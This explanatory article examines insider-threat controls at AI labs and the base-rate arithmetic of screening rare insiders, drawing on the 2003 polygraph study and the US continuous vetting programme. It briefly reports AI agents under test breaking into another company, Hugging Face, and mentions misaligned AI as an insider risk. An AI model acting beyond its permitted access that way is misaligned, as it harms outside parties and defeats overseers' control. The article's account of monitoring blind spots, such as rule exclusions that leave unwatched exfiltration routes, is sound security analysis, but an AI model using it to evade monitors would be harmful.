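# Continuous vetting and employee activity monitoring as insider controls at AI labs

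## What the controls are and what makes research staff hard to watch

Companies developing advanced AI employ thousands of people who work every day with material that rivals and foreign governments want. Security specialists use the word "insider" for someone who misuses access their organisation gave them. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* quotes the US government definition of insider risk, which covers harm through "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly". This includes both an engineer who sells files to a competitor and one whom a friendly stranger persuades to describe an experiment.

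Employers have two kinds of tools against insider threats. Continuous vetting runs ongoing, automated checks of records (criminal, financial, travel and others) on people who already have access. Activity monitoring logs and analyses what staff do on company systems. Both collect information about many honest people to find very few dishonest ones, so whom they wrongly flag, and how that harms those people, matters as much as whether they catch anyone.

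### What an insider can take

Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are the asset that security researchers worry about most. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, a US policy institute, estimated that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those prices are old, but the argument depends only on the gap between training and running costs. A thief with the weights avoids nearly all of the expense. He can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests, and the developer cannot see what he does with it.

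Training code and research results are smaller than model weights and in some ways worth more. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that Nevo co-authored, examines the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper. Such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen weights file works at once but is only one model, while thieves can use a stolen training method in every later model they build if they have the computers and engineers to do so. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to explain in a conversation.

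Private conversations are a target too. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Insiders at technology companies have also targeted user data. A Wall Street Journal story published in Mint that month cited the case of a Twitter employee whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying for Saudi Arabia, after he passed on private information about the kingdom's critics.

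How a person becomes an insider affects which controls could detect them. Nevo described recruiters who build a story around what the employee already believes, for instance that AI should be open to everyone or that the public deserves to know what a model can do, and who ask for small favours first. They seldom open with a bribe. If the employee later balks, the recruiters can use those favours for blackmail. Some states threaten the employee's relatives. A well-funded intelligence service may instead train a strong candidate and send them to apply for the job, though Nevo did not know how common that is.

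### The controls

John Carlin, a former US Justice Department official, told Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that some smaller companies he had advised "just haven't thought about it at all". The largest AI developers now recruit insider-threat specialists, and their job adverts are among the better public descriptions of the controls.

Pre-hire screening happens once, before a new employee gets an account. The employer or a contractor checks identity, past jobs and, where the law allows, criminal records, and recruiting and security staff read the results. In its job advert *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, OpenAI commits to considering qualified applicants with arrest or conviction records, as California's fair-chance laws require. Screening can expose a false name or an invented career. It does little against a trained infiltrator whose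 degrees are real, and nothing against someone who becomes a threat after joining.

Continuous vetting is meant to address that second gap. A new arrest, a bankruptcy or a foreign trip that the employee failed to report triggers an alert, and a security officer decides whether it should affect the person's access. Continuous vetting replaces periodic reinvestigation, the older practice of repeating a background investigation every five or ten years. Aviv Nahum told Mint that checking a person's identity and then trusting what they do afterwards misses threats that develop over time. His start-up sells insider-risk software, but Nevo's account of slow recruitment supports his claim. Repeated record checks remain mainly a government practice. OpenAI's advert and Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator* advert describe logs, alerts and inquiries but don't mention repeated record checks on staff.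 Job adverts are weak evidence of what a company doesn't do, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also reserve government-style clearance for the highest of their five levels of protection.

User-activity monitoring records what a person does on the organisation's devices and networks: logins, files opened, commands run, and sometimes messages and screen contents. The records flow into a central store that security teams call a SIEM (security information and event management system). There are too many for people to read, so software screens them first and people look only at what it flags. Anthropic's job advert for a *Security Software Engineer, Detection Platform Infrastructure*, for example, describes building pipelines for "massive amounts of security telemetry".

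Data-loss prevention (DLP) software is narrower. It inspects data on the move and blocks or reports transfers that break a rule, such as source code going to a private email address or a labelled document going to a USB stick. Security staff write the rules and receive the reports, and an earlier OpenAI advert made one person responsible for both designing these controls and carrying out the investigations that follow. A stricter version blocks every route that nobody has approved. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had adopted such a "deny-by-default" rule for outside connections. Neither version can inspect what an employee remembers.

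Behaviour analytics software models each person's usual activity and that of their peers, scores how far today's activity departs from it, and gives an analyst a ranked list of anomalies to investigate. It needs no rule about a particular file or destination. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026), a paper on nuclear sites from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, argues for automation because the signs of an insider are subtle and human reviewers cannot watch large streams of data without a break. It also notes that little data on real insiders exists. That scarcity weakens the case for automation, because developers have few real examples on which to test the software.

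Colleagues can report behavioural indicators, observable signs such as unexplained money or a sudden grievance, to a manager or the security team. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that in most cases somebody around the insider had suspected something, so catching insiders depends heavily on whether those people speak up. Training aims to make reporting more likely. According to Mint, OpenAI has told staff about a spy who took a child to a San Francisco playground to befriend an employee there, and it asks them to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners. Colleagues' reports are the least precise of all these data and can reflect the reporter's prejudices.

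### From log entry to outcome

A hypothetical case shows how the controls work together. At 1.40 on a Sunday morning, a researcher's laptop sends 30 gigabytes to a storage account outside the company. The monitoring software logs the time, user, device, destination and volume. A DLP rule fires because the destination is not on the approved list, and the behaviour-analytics score rises because the researcher has never used that service. The SIEM combines the two signals into one alert and queues it.

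The next step is triage, the quick sorting of alerts, which is the first duty listed in Anthropic's advert. The investigator looks for an ordinary explanation. Perhaps the storage belongs to a university partner and the project lead approved the transfer on Friday. If so, the investigator notes the reason and closes the alert, and the researcher may never learn there was one.

If no explanation turns up, an inquiry begins. The investigator pulls older logs to see whether the transfer was the first, and may search public sources for a new company in the researcher's name. Anthropic's investigators work with IT, Legal and HR, keep written documentation, and conduct "sensitive interviews". The interview is probably when an innocent person first feels the effects of being monitored. A guilty person learns from it that the company is investigating, which is a reason to secure the logs beforehand.

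The outcome may be an apology, a warning about policy, loss of access, dismissal or a call to the police. A false alarm should also lead to changes in the system. OpenAI wants its engineers to "develop, measure, and tune detection rules" and to balance preventive controls against the friction they cause users. Neither company's advert gives figures for total alerts or false alarms.

A test's sensitivity is the share of real insiders it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged people who are real insiders. The base rate is the share of all the people screened who are real insiders. When the base rate is very low, even a test that seldom errs will flag mostly innocent people.

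### Deterring, detecting and reconstructing

Anthropic says its insider-risk team's job is to "deter, identify, investigate and mitigate" risks. Discussions of monitoring often don't distinguish between deterring, identifying and investigating, although a system can do one of them well and another badly.

Monitoring can deter someone who has not yet taken anything, but only if that person knows about it. Successful deterrence is hard to observe because a theft that never happened leaves no log entry. Detection requires a rule that triggers an alert during the theft or soon after, and a person who reads the alert in time. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that without a camera always on employees, or a check each time they leave the building, "that stuff is hard to catch".

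Reconstructing events requires much less of a monitoring system than detecting them as they happen. If the logs are complete, investigators can go back to them after a resignation or a tip and work out who copied what, even if nobody was watching at the time. A conviction that rests on logs is therefore good evidence that the company could reconstruct events, but weak evidence that it could detect them. The difference matters a great deal for some assets, such as model weights. Nevo saw almost nothing that could prevent misuse of the weights once a hostile state had a copy, and knowing exactly how the state got them does not recover them.

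These purposes also require different designs. Deterrence requires telling staff about the controls, but a detection rule loses much of its value once they know the threshold that triggers it. Reconstructing past events requires keeping all records for years, and nearly all of those records concern people who did nothing wrong.

### Why research work confuses monitoring

Behaviour analytics suits routine jobs. If a payroll clerk opens engineering drawings, for example, it stands out. A researcher's job is to do new things, so much of what a malicious insider would do looks like ordinary research.

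Research staff have broad access to begin with. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a November 2026 Reuters story carried by NDTV, cites five people familiar with the company who described a single repository holding most of OpenAI's code, where anyone with access could read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. When staff are allowed to read everything, they can look through unrelated projects without breaking a rule. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights. The story adds that the repository's disorder may once have deterred intruders, but that AI agents can now search through it.

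The obvious remedy is need to know, the rule that staff reach only the information their own work requires. OpenAI has applied it to some projects. City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*, from 2025, described "information tenting", under which only people whom the company has formally admitted to a project may discuss it, and reported that the system had frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that researchers often need to combine findings from several areas, which strict compartments prevent. The rule would help monitoring as well as secrecy, since logged requests for closed projects are informative in a way that glances at open ones are not. Nevo's arithmetic also supports restricting access. If 50 people can read the weights and each has a 98 percent chance of not leaking them, the chance that none of them does is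 only a little over a third. The 98 percent is a supposition, and the calculation treats the 50 people as independent, but it shows how quickly the risk of a leak grows as access widens.

The volume and timing of activity are poor clues too. Machine learning staff routinely move large datasets and saved copies of half-trained models between machines, and they log on at night when a training run crashes. Anthropic offers flexible hours and expects most staff to be in an office only a quarter of the time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe AI research as happening in homes, coworking spaces, conference venues and hotels. Monitoring software that assumes a fixed workplace will flag each new network as an anomaly.

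Experiments also make research staff hard to monitor. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees often modified internal tools, including the sandboxes (sealed environments for stress-testing models), and that the changes were not always checked for security holes. OpenAI says it now reviews these tools regularly. With detection rules, it is hard to distinguish an engineer who loosens a sandbox to finish a test from one who does it to prepare a way out. Researchers who measure whether a model can hack produce hacking traffic on purpose, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI agents under test broke into another company, Hugging Face. When an agent works under an employee's account, actions the employee may not have chosen are logged under the employee's name.

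Staff turnover makes the baseline of normal behaviour even less reliable. Mint reported that the leading companies had added thousands of employees quickly, and software has little history to compare a new hire's behaviour with. People also often move between rivals. OpenAI and Apple are in litigation over claims that recruits took confidential files with them, and xAI has sued an engineer who left for OpenAI. Investigators look for a burst of downloads before a resignation, but honest leavers also collect their payslips, publications and notes they believe are their own.

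Nationality is the feature that most easily leads to unjust treatment on weak evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the field's top talent. Relatives abroad can be a real risk, because a state can threaten an employee's parents if they are within its reach. But trips abroad, foreign bank accounts and calls to family overseas are routine for a large part of the workforce, so they are almost useless as indicators. City AM reported concern in 2025 that suspicion in the industry was falling on people of Asian descent, especially in posts that require a high degree of trust. Employees who expect that kind of suspicion also have a reason not to report an approach from a foreign official, which is the report the security team most needs.

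## The 2003 polygraph study and the arithmetic of rare insiders

In the late 1990s the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, had much the same problem AI developers have now. Thousands of its research staff had access to secrets, and presumably very few of them were spies. In March 1999, after the case of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos weapons scientist whom the government suspected of spying for China, the department began work on its first polygraph (lie-detector) screening programme, which it expected to cover about 800 people. Congress raised that number to 13,000 in October and widened the programme again the following year, as Cumming recounted in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003).

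The scientific review that followed, *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), examined whether polygraph tests are valid, above all for screening staff. A committee of the National Research Council, which was the working arm of the US National Academies, carried it out. The National Academies announced the conclusion a few months before the book came out, in the news release *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (October 2002), which advised the government not to rely on the tests to find spies among its employees.

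US law stops most private employers from using lie detectors on staff, so AI companies are unlikely to copy the programme. But the committee pointed out that its arithmetic applies to any test of similar accuracy, including software that scores log entries.

### What the committee reviewed

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner uses the charts to judge whether the person is lying. The committee used 57 studies to estimate how often these judgments are right. All of the studies concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and only four added the generic questions that screeners ask. Most of the research fell below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding. The committee thought that both laboratory and field studies probably exaggerated the test's accuracy.

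With reservations, the 2003 study concluded that when an examiner asks about a known event, and the person has not trained to beat the test, a polygraph separates lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection". Screening is harder because there is no known event to ask about. People know whether they took a file home yesterday, but someone asked whether he has ever revealed classified information may remember a careless remark to his wife and react as a liar would, even though he has done nothing that would concern investigators looking for spies. The committee also worried that serious spies could learn to control their responses, since they have the strongest reasons to practise.

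The 2003 study concluded that the polygraph's accuracy is "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies". The Department of Energy still used polygraph screening in 2009, when the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* set out options for Congress that ranged from expanding the programme to abolishing it.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

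The committee illustrated the problem with 10,000 hypothetical employees, 10 of them spies. It gave the polygraph an accuracy index of 0.90, which it considered higher than the real test could reach. The index is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At a given accuracy, the results depend on the threshold, the score at which the examiner fails someone.

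| Threshold | Spies who fail (of 10) | Loyal employees who fail (of 9,990) | Spies as a share of all who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to spare loyal staff | 2 | 39 | 4.9% |

One threshold therefore catches 8 spies and fails about 1,600 innocent people. The other requires stronger signs of deception to fail someone, so it catches only 2 spies but fails about 40 innocent people. Moving a test's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A more accurate test would reduce both, but the committee found no alternative that outperformed the polygraph.

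The second threshold classifies more than 99.5 percent of the workforce correctly, but passing all 10,000 people untested would be correct for 99.9 percent. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for judging an insider-detection product, and other summary scores can mislead too. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a synthetic test of language models as insider-threat detectors, two models had the same headline score, yet one escalated 3 people and the other 41.

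Passing the test is also weak evidence that someone is not a spy. Under the second threshold, 8 of the 9,959 people who pass are spies, or about 1 in 1,245, compared with 1 in 1,000 before testing. Yet the National Research Council committee met officials at several agencies, including the FBI, who regarded people who passed as "cleared". It feared that agencies would relax other precautions because of such results.

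Those agencies appeared to use lenient thresholds, which the committee called "friendly". The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations in which 290 people, about 3 percent, showed significant responses or volunteered substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau tested some 700 staff and had unresolved results for fewer than 1 percent. The committee judged that if Hanssen had been tested three times in his 15 years of spying, he would probably have passed until he had already done considerable damage.

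### Bayes' rule and the false-alarm rate

The low share of spies among those who fail follows from three numbers. Take a workforce of N people, a base rate b, a sensitivity s and a false-positive rate f. There are b × N insiders, and the test flags s × b × N of them. There are (1 − b) × N innocent people, and the test flags f × (1 − b) × N of them. Precision is the flagged insiders divided by everyone flagged, and N cancels out:

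precision = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the precision. At the committee's first threshold, the base rate b is 0.001, the sensitivity s is 0.8 and the false-positive rate f is about 0.16, so precision is 0.0008 divided by 0.1606, or about 0.5%.

The same rule is easier to use with odds. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 1 to 999. A failed test multiplies them by s/f, here 0.8/0.16, or 5. The new odds are 5 to 999, about 1 to 200. A factor of 5 would often be enough to decide between two roughly equal possibilities, but here an employee who fails the test is still very unlikely to be a spy.

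The committee calculated that the base rate affects the number of innocent people flagged for each guilty one far more than the test's threshold or accuracy does. That number is about 1,000 times higher when 1 person in 1,000 is guilty than when 1 in 2 is. When the committee applied the same hypothetical test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed were guilty, depending on the threshold. Detectives' good experience with polygraphs therefore doesn't justify using them to screen a workforce.

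Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the rule to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when judging evidence. He illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both the sick and the healthy. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

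His computer example was a small site with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Only 2 records in 100,000 therefore belong to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusive record and wrongly flags 1 innocent record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusive records, the share falls to 58 percent. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of the alarms are genuine even with perfect detection, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off".

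Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks. He compared published results with his target false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Systems that flagged unusual behaviour had rates at least ten times higher, while some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target.

He was careful not to overstate this. His intrusion rates were assumptions, he treated all intrusions as equally hard to detect, and he acknowledged that an impostor might leave traces in many more than ten records. The number of records matters for insiders because an employee who copies files for weeks gives a detector more chances to catch him than one who copies a single file on his last day.

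### A lab with 4,000 staff

Suppose an AI company has 4,000 employees, 4 of whom are insiders. Its monitoring system flags 90 percent of insiders and, over a year, 1 percent of innocent staff. These figures are invented, and they assume better accuracy than the polygraph's. On average, the system flags 3.6 insiders and 40 of the 3,996 innocent people. Its precision is 3.6 divided by 43.6, or about 8 percent, so it flags about eleven innocent people for every insider.

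Axelsson's conclusion holds here too. Raising sensitivity from 90 to 100 percent increases precision only to 9 percent, while halving the false-positive rate increases it to 15 percent. For half the flagged people to be insiders, the system would have to flag no more than about 1 in 1,100 innocent employees each year.

The time period matters as much as the percentage, because monitoring software checks people far more often than once a year. Suppose it examines each person's activity every working day and raises a false alert on 0.1 percent of those person-days. With 4,000 people working 250 days a year, that is 1,000 false alerts in a million person-days, or four every working day. If the alerts fell at random, about 22 percent of innocent staff, some 880 people, would trigger at least one each year. To keep the share of innocent staff flagged each year at 1 percent, the daily rate would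 have to be about 1 in 25,000.

If an analyst spends half an hour on each of 1,000 alerts, and a further ten hours of log-reading and questions on one in ten, the total is 1,500 hours, or most of one analyst's working year. A large AI company can afford that. But this calculation covers only one rule with a 0.1 percent error rate, and a company that ran ten such rules would need eight or nine analysts. If each insider whom the system catches triggers one alert, the analysts would see a genuine alert about every 70 working days.

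### Adding a second test

Doctors screen for rare diseases despite the same arithmetic. They use a cheap test to find a group in which the disease is much more common, then a better test, such as a biopsy, to determine who in that group is sick. An AI company can do the same. Suppose it gives a second test only to the 44 or so people flagged by the first, and this test catches 90 percent of insiders and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent people. It would flag 2 of the 40 innocent people and 3.24 of the 3.6 insiders, raising precision from 8 to about 62 percent.

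Requiring someone to fail both tests also lowers sensitivity, because the sensitivities multiply just as the false-positive rates do, as the National Research Council explained in an appendix on combining tests. Sensitivity falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent. If the company instead acts on a failure in either test, sensitivity rises to 99 percent, but the company will flag about 238 innocent people and precision will drop below 2 percent.

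| Design | Insiders flagged | Innocent staff flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on all 4,000 | 3.6 of 4 | 40 | 8% |
| Second test, independent, on those flagged | 3.24 of 4 | 2 | 62% |
| Second test that repeats a quarter of the false alarms | 3.24 of 4 | 10 | 24% |
| Second test that repeats half of the false alarms | 3.24 of 4 | 20 | 14% |
| Flag anyone who fails either test | 3.96 of 4 | 238 | 2% |

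The 62 percent figure also assumes that the two tests are independent, meaning that an innocent person who fails the first is no more likely than other innocent people to fail the second. That is hard to achieve when both tests use the same logs. If a researcher moves 30 gigabytes at night because a training run has crashed, the transfer may trigger a volume rule, and a behaviour score will then flag it for the same reason. Even if the second test still flags only 5 percent of innocent staff overall, the gain disappears quickly when those errors fall on people who failed the first, as the table shows. If guilty insiders who fail the first test are nearly certain to fail the second, sensitivity stays close to 90 percent, but the false alarms still keep precision low.

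An interview is a poor second test if the interviewer has read the alert. The council noted that letting polygraph examiners see earlier judgments makes them agree more and would probably make the final decision less accurate. It also cited evidence that truthful people may have the same physical responses as liars when others believe they are guilty.

The committee objected to two-stage screening with polygraphs mainly because no better follow-up test existed. An AI company is in a stronger position than the Energy Department was, because a data-loss prevention alert identifies a particular transfer that an investigator can check with the people involved. This is more like a criminal inquiry than a general screening. A score that only ranks someone's behaviour as unusual gives the investigator much less to check.

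Some systems combine hundreds of weak indicators instead of two strong tests, on the theory that innocent people won't match many at once. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) analyzes a system with 1,000 indicators, each of which matches an innocent person 0.5% of the time. An innocent person's chance of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance is about 3 in 10^35. But software that flags anybody who matches any 15 of the 1,000 will flag 226 innocent people in every million, because a typical person matches five by accident. That is about one person in a staff of 4,000, which seems tolerable, but the real number could be higher because the calculation treats the indicators as independent. One family visit abroad can produce a foreign payment, a new network and logins at odd hours.

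### Watching fewer people

Screening only the staff whose access could do the most damage can also improve precision. Suppose 100 of the 4,000 employees can reach the model weights and 1 of them is an insider. The original test, with 90 percent sensitivity and a 1 percent false positive rate, would flag on average 0.9 insiders and 0.99 innocent people, for a precision of about 48 percent.

Nearly all of that gain comes from the assumption that 1 of the 100 is an insider. If insiders are no more common in this group than elsewhere, the expected number is 0.1. The test then flags 0.09 insiders for about every 1 innocent person, and precision is back at 8 percent. The National Research Council had criticised an official commission on FBI security, led by the former FBI director William Webster, for the same mistake. The commission claimed that testing only the highest-risk staff would minimise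 false positives. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives and the cost of investigating them, but it doesn't make any single positive result more reliable.

The rate of insiders is probably higher among people with access to weights, because a foreign service would try hardest to recruit them or to place someone in the group, and a person who wants to steal weights has a motive to apply for a post there. Nobody has measured how much higher the rate is. The other three insiders, who may be copying training code, are outside this smaller group.

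The better argument for concentrating on this group is that missing a thief with access to weights could be disastrous, which justifies a threshold that catches more insiders but raises more false alarms. With only 100 people to watch, even a 5 percent false-positive rate means five inquiries a year, few enough for an experienced investigator to handle each with care. The council similarly reasoned that suspicious thresholds make more sense for jobs in which a missed spy could do more harm.

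### Leads and deterrents

Security teams reply that an alert is only a lead, and that because nobody loses a job over a high score alone, it hardly matters that most high scores are wrong. The National Research Council likewise said that if agencies used polygraphs at all, a failed test should trigger further investigation and never justify action against an employee by itself.

Agencies have found this hard to do. Webster's commission reported that the CIA had once accumulated "several hundred unresolved polygraph cases", and that the officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years, without being found guilty of anything. Investigators could neither confirm nor dispel the suspicions, because it is hard to prove that a person has never spied. A company that treats alerts as leads therefore needs a rule for closing them and enough investigators to reach a conclusion quickly.

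*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma in day-to-day operations. Acting on every signal takes too much work because so many are false, but ignoring them makes the detector pointless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies as a response. Risk-based alerting, which security teams have used since about 2018, also accumulates evidence before alerting an analyst. Each suspicious event adds points to a user or machine, with more points for sensitive systems, and an alert goes out only when the total is high enough. According to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026), one team reported that its true-positive rate, apparently meaning the share of alerts that proved justified, rose from 7 to 33 percent. Such figures come from teams that adopted the method, and failures are less likely to be published.

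Waiting for evidence to accumulate can catch a slow thief, but it works badly against one who copies model weights in a single night, since the theft is over too soon. A company can address this by matching its response to the strength of the evidence. Holding a large transfer until a colleague confirms it delays an honest researcher by perhaps an hour, so the company can tolerate frequent false alarms. Suspending the researcher could interrupt their work for months and damage their reputation. False alarms are therefore much less harmful in controls that stop files than in those that accuse people.

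The other common defence of monitoring is deterrence, which does not depend on precision. If staff believe that the company will catch them, some will not try. Successful deterrence lowers precision. If monitoring persuades two of the four insiders to leave the files alone, the system flags 1.8 insiders and still flags 40 innocent people, so precision halves to about 4 percent even though the company is safer.

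The National Research Council accepted that polygraphs probably deter some people and prompt some confessions. But it attributed those effects to people's beliefs about the machine, and found no evidence that a real polygraph draws out more admissions than an inert box the subject believes is real. It also observed that deterrence weakens once people learn that nobody ever fails, and that evidence of poor accuracy will undermine belief in the test in the long run. Polygraphs may therefore deter fewer people at AI companies, where many employees can do this arithmetic themselves.

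The study's committee was struck by how little research existed on what deters insiders. Without such research, deterrence can justify almost any amount of monitoring, because nobody can show that a system has failed to deter. The benefit may still be real. A company that relies on deterrence could set a lenient threshold, flag very few people and keep much of the effect, but it would then have to stop counting on the system to detect spies.

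### What false alarms cost

The burden falls first on the analysts who handle the alerts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines alert fatigue as the point at which any of three measures exceeds what a site can tolerate: the share of alerts that nobody investigates, the false-positive rate, or the decline in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. In the example of the AI company, more than 99 percent of the warnings are false.

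*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that one large security centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01 percent related to real attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Nearly half correctly matched the activity they were meant to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. The 21 practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic) also attributed most false positives to legitimate behaviour that triggered an alarm as designed. These centres mostly watch for outside attackers. False alarms of this kind should be even more common when monitoring insiders, because an employee's account has permission for most of what it does.

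Tired teams also narrow the rules that produce alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) distinguishes this habit from methods that sort alerts after a rule has produced them, and finds that practitioners describe doing it. Each exclusion stops alerts about a nuisance, such as nightly transfers by one research group, and stays in the rule permanently. An insider in that group then has an unmonitored way to move data out of the company, while the team's false-positive figures improve.

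With a 1 percent chance of a false flag each year, an innocent employee who stays ten years has nearly a 10 percent chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors are random. The National Research Council warned that agencies could interrupt the careers of hundreds of innocent people to stop one potential spy. It also expected screening to lower morale and cause people with scarce skills to leave or never apply, some for fear of a false result. Security also suffers when the people who leave are the ones who understand the systems best.

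The errors are more harmful because they fall repeatedly on the same people, those whose work or family life is unusual. Pollanen argues that unequal exposure to surveillance produces far more unequal results, and extending his example shows how large the effect is. An ordinary person matches an average of 5 of his 1,000 indicators by chance, and with a threshold of 15 matches, the software flags about 0.02 percent of such people. If the innocent members of another group matched twice as often because they have family abroad, they would match 10 indicators on average, and the same threshold would flag about 8 percent of them, some 370 times the rate for everyone else.

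If 1,000 of the 4,000 staff belonged to that group, the software would flag about 83 of them and perhaps 1 of the remaining 3,000. Doubling the rate of every indicator is an extreme assumption, but at one and a half times the ordinary rate the software would still flag about 1 percent of the group, 45 times the rate among their colleagues. An investigator would see that nearly everyone on the list was foreign-born and might conclude that foreign-born staff were the danger.

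### How many insiders there really are

Every precision figure above depends on an assumed number of insiders, and nobody knows the real number. The National Research Council said the same about federal agencies, but thought rough bounds were possible. At the time, the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Even if the security agencies had ten times as many major threats as publicly reported, the council thought the rate would almost certainly be far below 1 percent.

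For the AI company with 4,000 staff, changing only the assumed share of insiders greatly changes precision. If one employee in 10,000 is an insider, fewer than 1 percent of the people flagged would be insiders. The figure rises to 8 percent at one in 1,000 and 48 percent at one in 100. Nevo supposed in his interview that any given person has a 2 percent chance of leaking the weights, which would give 65 percent. A security manager who says most alerts are justified and an employee who says most are unjust could both be reasoning correctly from different guesses about how common insiders are.

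They may also be counting different things. The council thought that passing classified information to unauthorised people, which includes "pillow talk", was probably far more common than espionage. At an AI company the equivalent might be an engineer who keeps copies of his own code when he leaves, or a researcher who tells a friend about an unreleased model. If those people count as insiders, the base rate and the precision both rise, but the chance that a flagged person works for a foreign state stays just as low.

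A company can't tell from its own records how many insiders it has, because they contain only the ones it has caught. If its system misses most insiders, its workforce will look honest. The direct way to find out would be to investigate staff at random. But a company with four insiders among 4,000 employees would have to audit about 2,100 people, more than half its workforce, to be about 95 percent sure of finding at least one, even if the audits never missed a guilty person.

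## Trusted Workforce 2.0, the US government's continuous vetting programme

Continuous vetting checks records rather than bodily responses, and the US government now applies it to more than four million people. The federal programme is part of Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018 and covers how agencies decide whom to trust with secrets and sensitive jobs. The AI companies' job adverts describe nothing comparable, so it provides the best available evidence of what repeated record checks find.

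### Ten years between checks

Federal staff and contractors need a security clearance to see classified information, usually at the Secret or Top Secret level. Under the old system, an investigator looked into a person's past before an agency granted the clearance. The Defense Department then repeated the investigation every ten years for Secret clearances and every five for Top Secret. Between investigations, it relied on people to report their own arrests and debts, or on their supervisors and colleagues to do so.

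In September 2013 Aaron Alexis, a contractor with a Secret clearance, shot and killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard. Police had arrested him twice since he received the clearance, but his next reinvestigation was still years away. ClearanceJobs (2025), a recruitment site for people with clearances, says the shooting did more to prompt vetting reform than the earlier leak of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. Pressure for reform grew in 2015, when the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that attackers had stolen the vetting records of about 22 million people.

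Reinvestigations also took up investigators' time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2017 that fewer agencies were completing reinvestigations on time than in 2012. By April 2018 the backlog of all kinds of investigations had reached about 725,000 cases, according to GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2025). A new employee could therefore wait months to start work while investigators re-examined people who had done nothing wrong.

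The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials who oversee vetting across the government, launched Trusted Workforce 2.0 in March 2018. That June, a government memorandum allowed agencies to put people into automated checks instead of reinvestigating them on schedule (DCSA, 2020). The memorandum's title described it as measures to reduce the inventory of investigations, so saving labour was a motive from the start, alongside better security.

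The Defense Department set up the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) in 2019. DCSA conducts about 95 percent of the government's background investigations, according to *Personnel Vetting*, a GAO director's testimony to Congress (Czyz, 2026). It also runs most of the continuous vetting.

### From an arrest record to a decision

The automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. Travel records can reveal an unreported foreign trip. Agencies can add their own data, and many use Rap Back, an FBI service that notifies them when an enrolled person acquires a new criminal record.

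Suppose police arrest an engineer with a Secret clearance for drunk driving. The arrest enters a criminal database, and DCSA's software compares it with a list of thresholds. *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, a guide from a job board for cleared workers, gives misdemeanour arrests within the past five years as an example of a threshold. If the arrest meets the threshold, the software sends an alert to an analyst.

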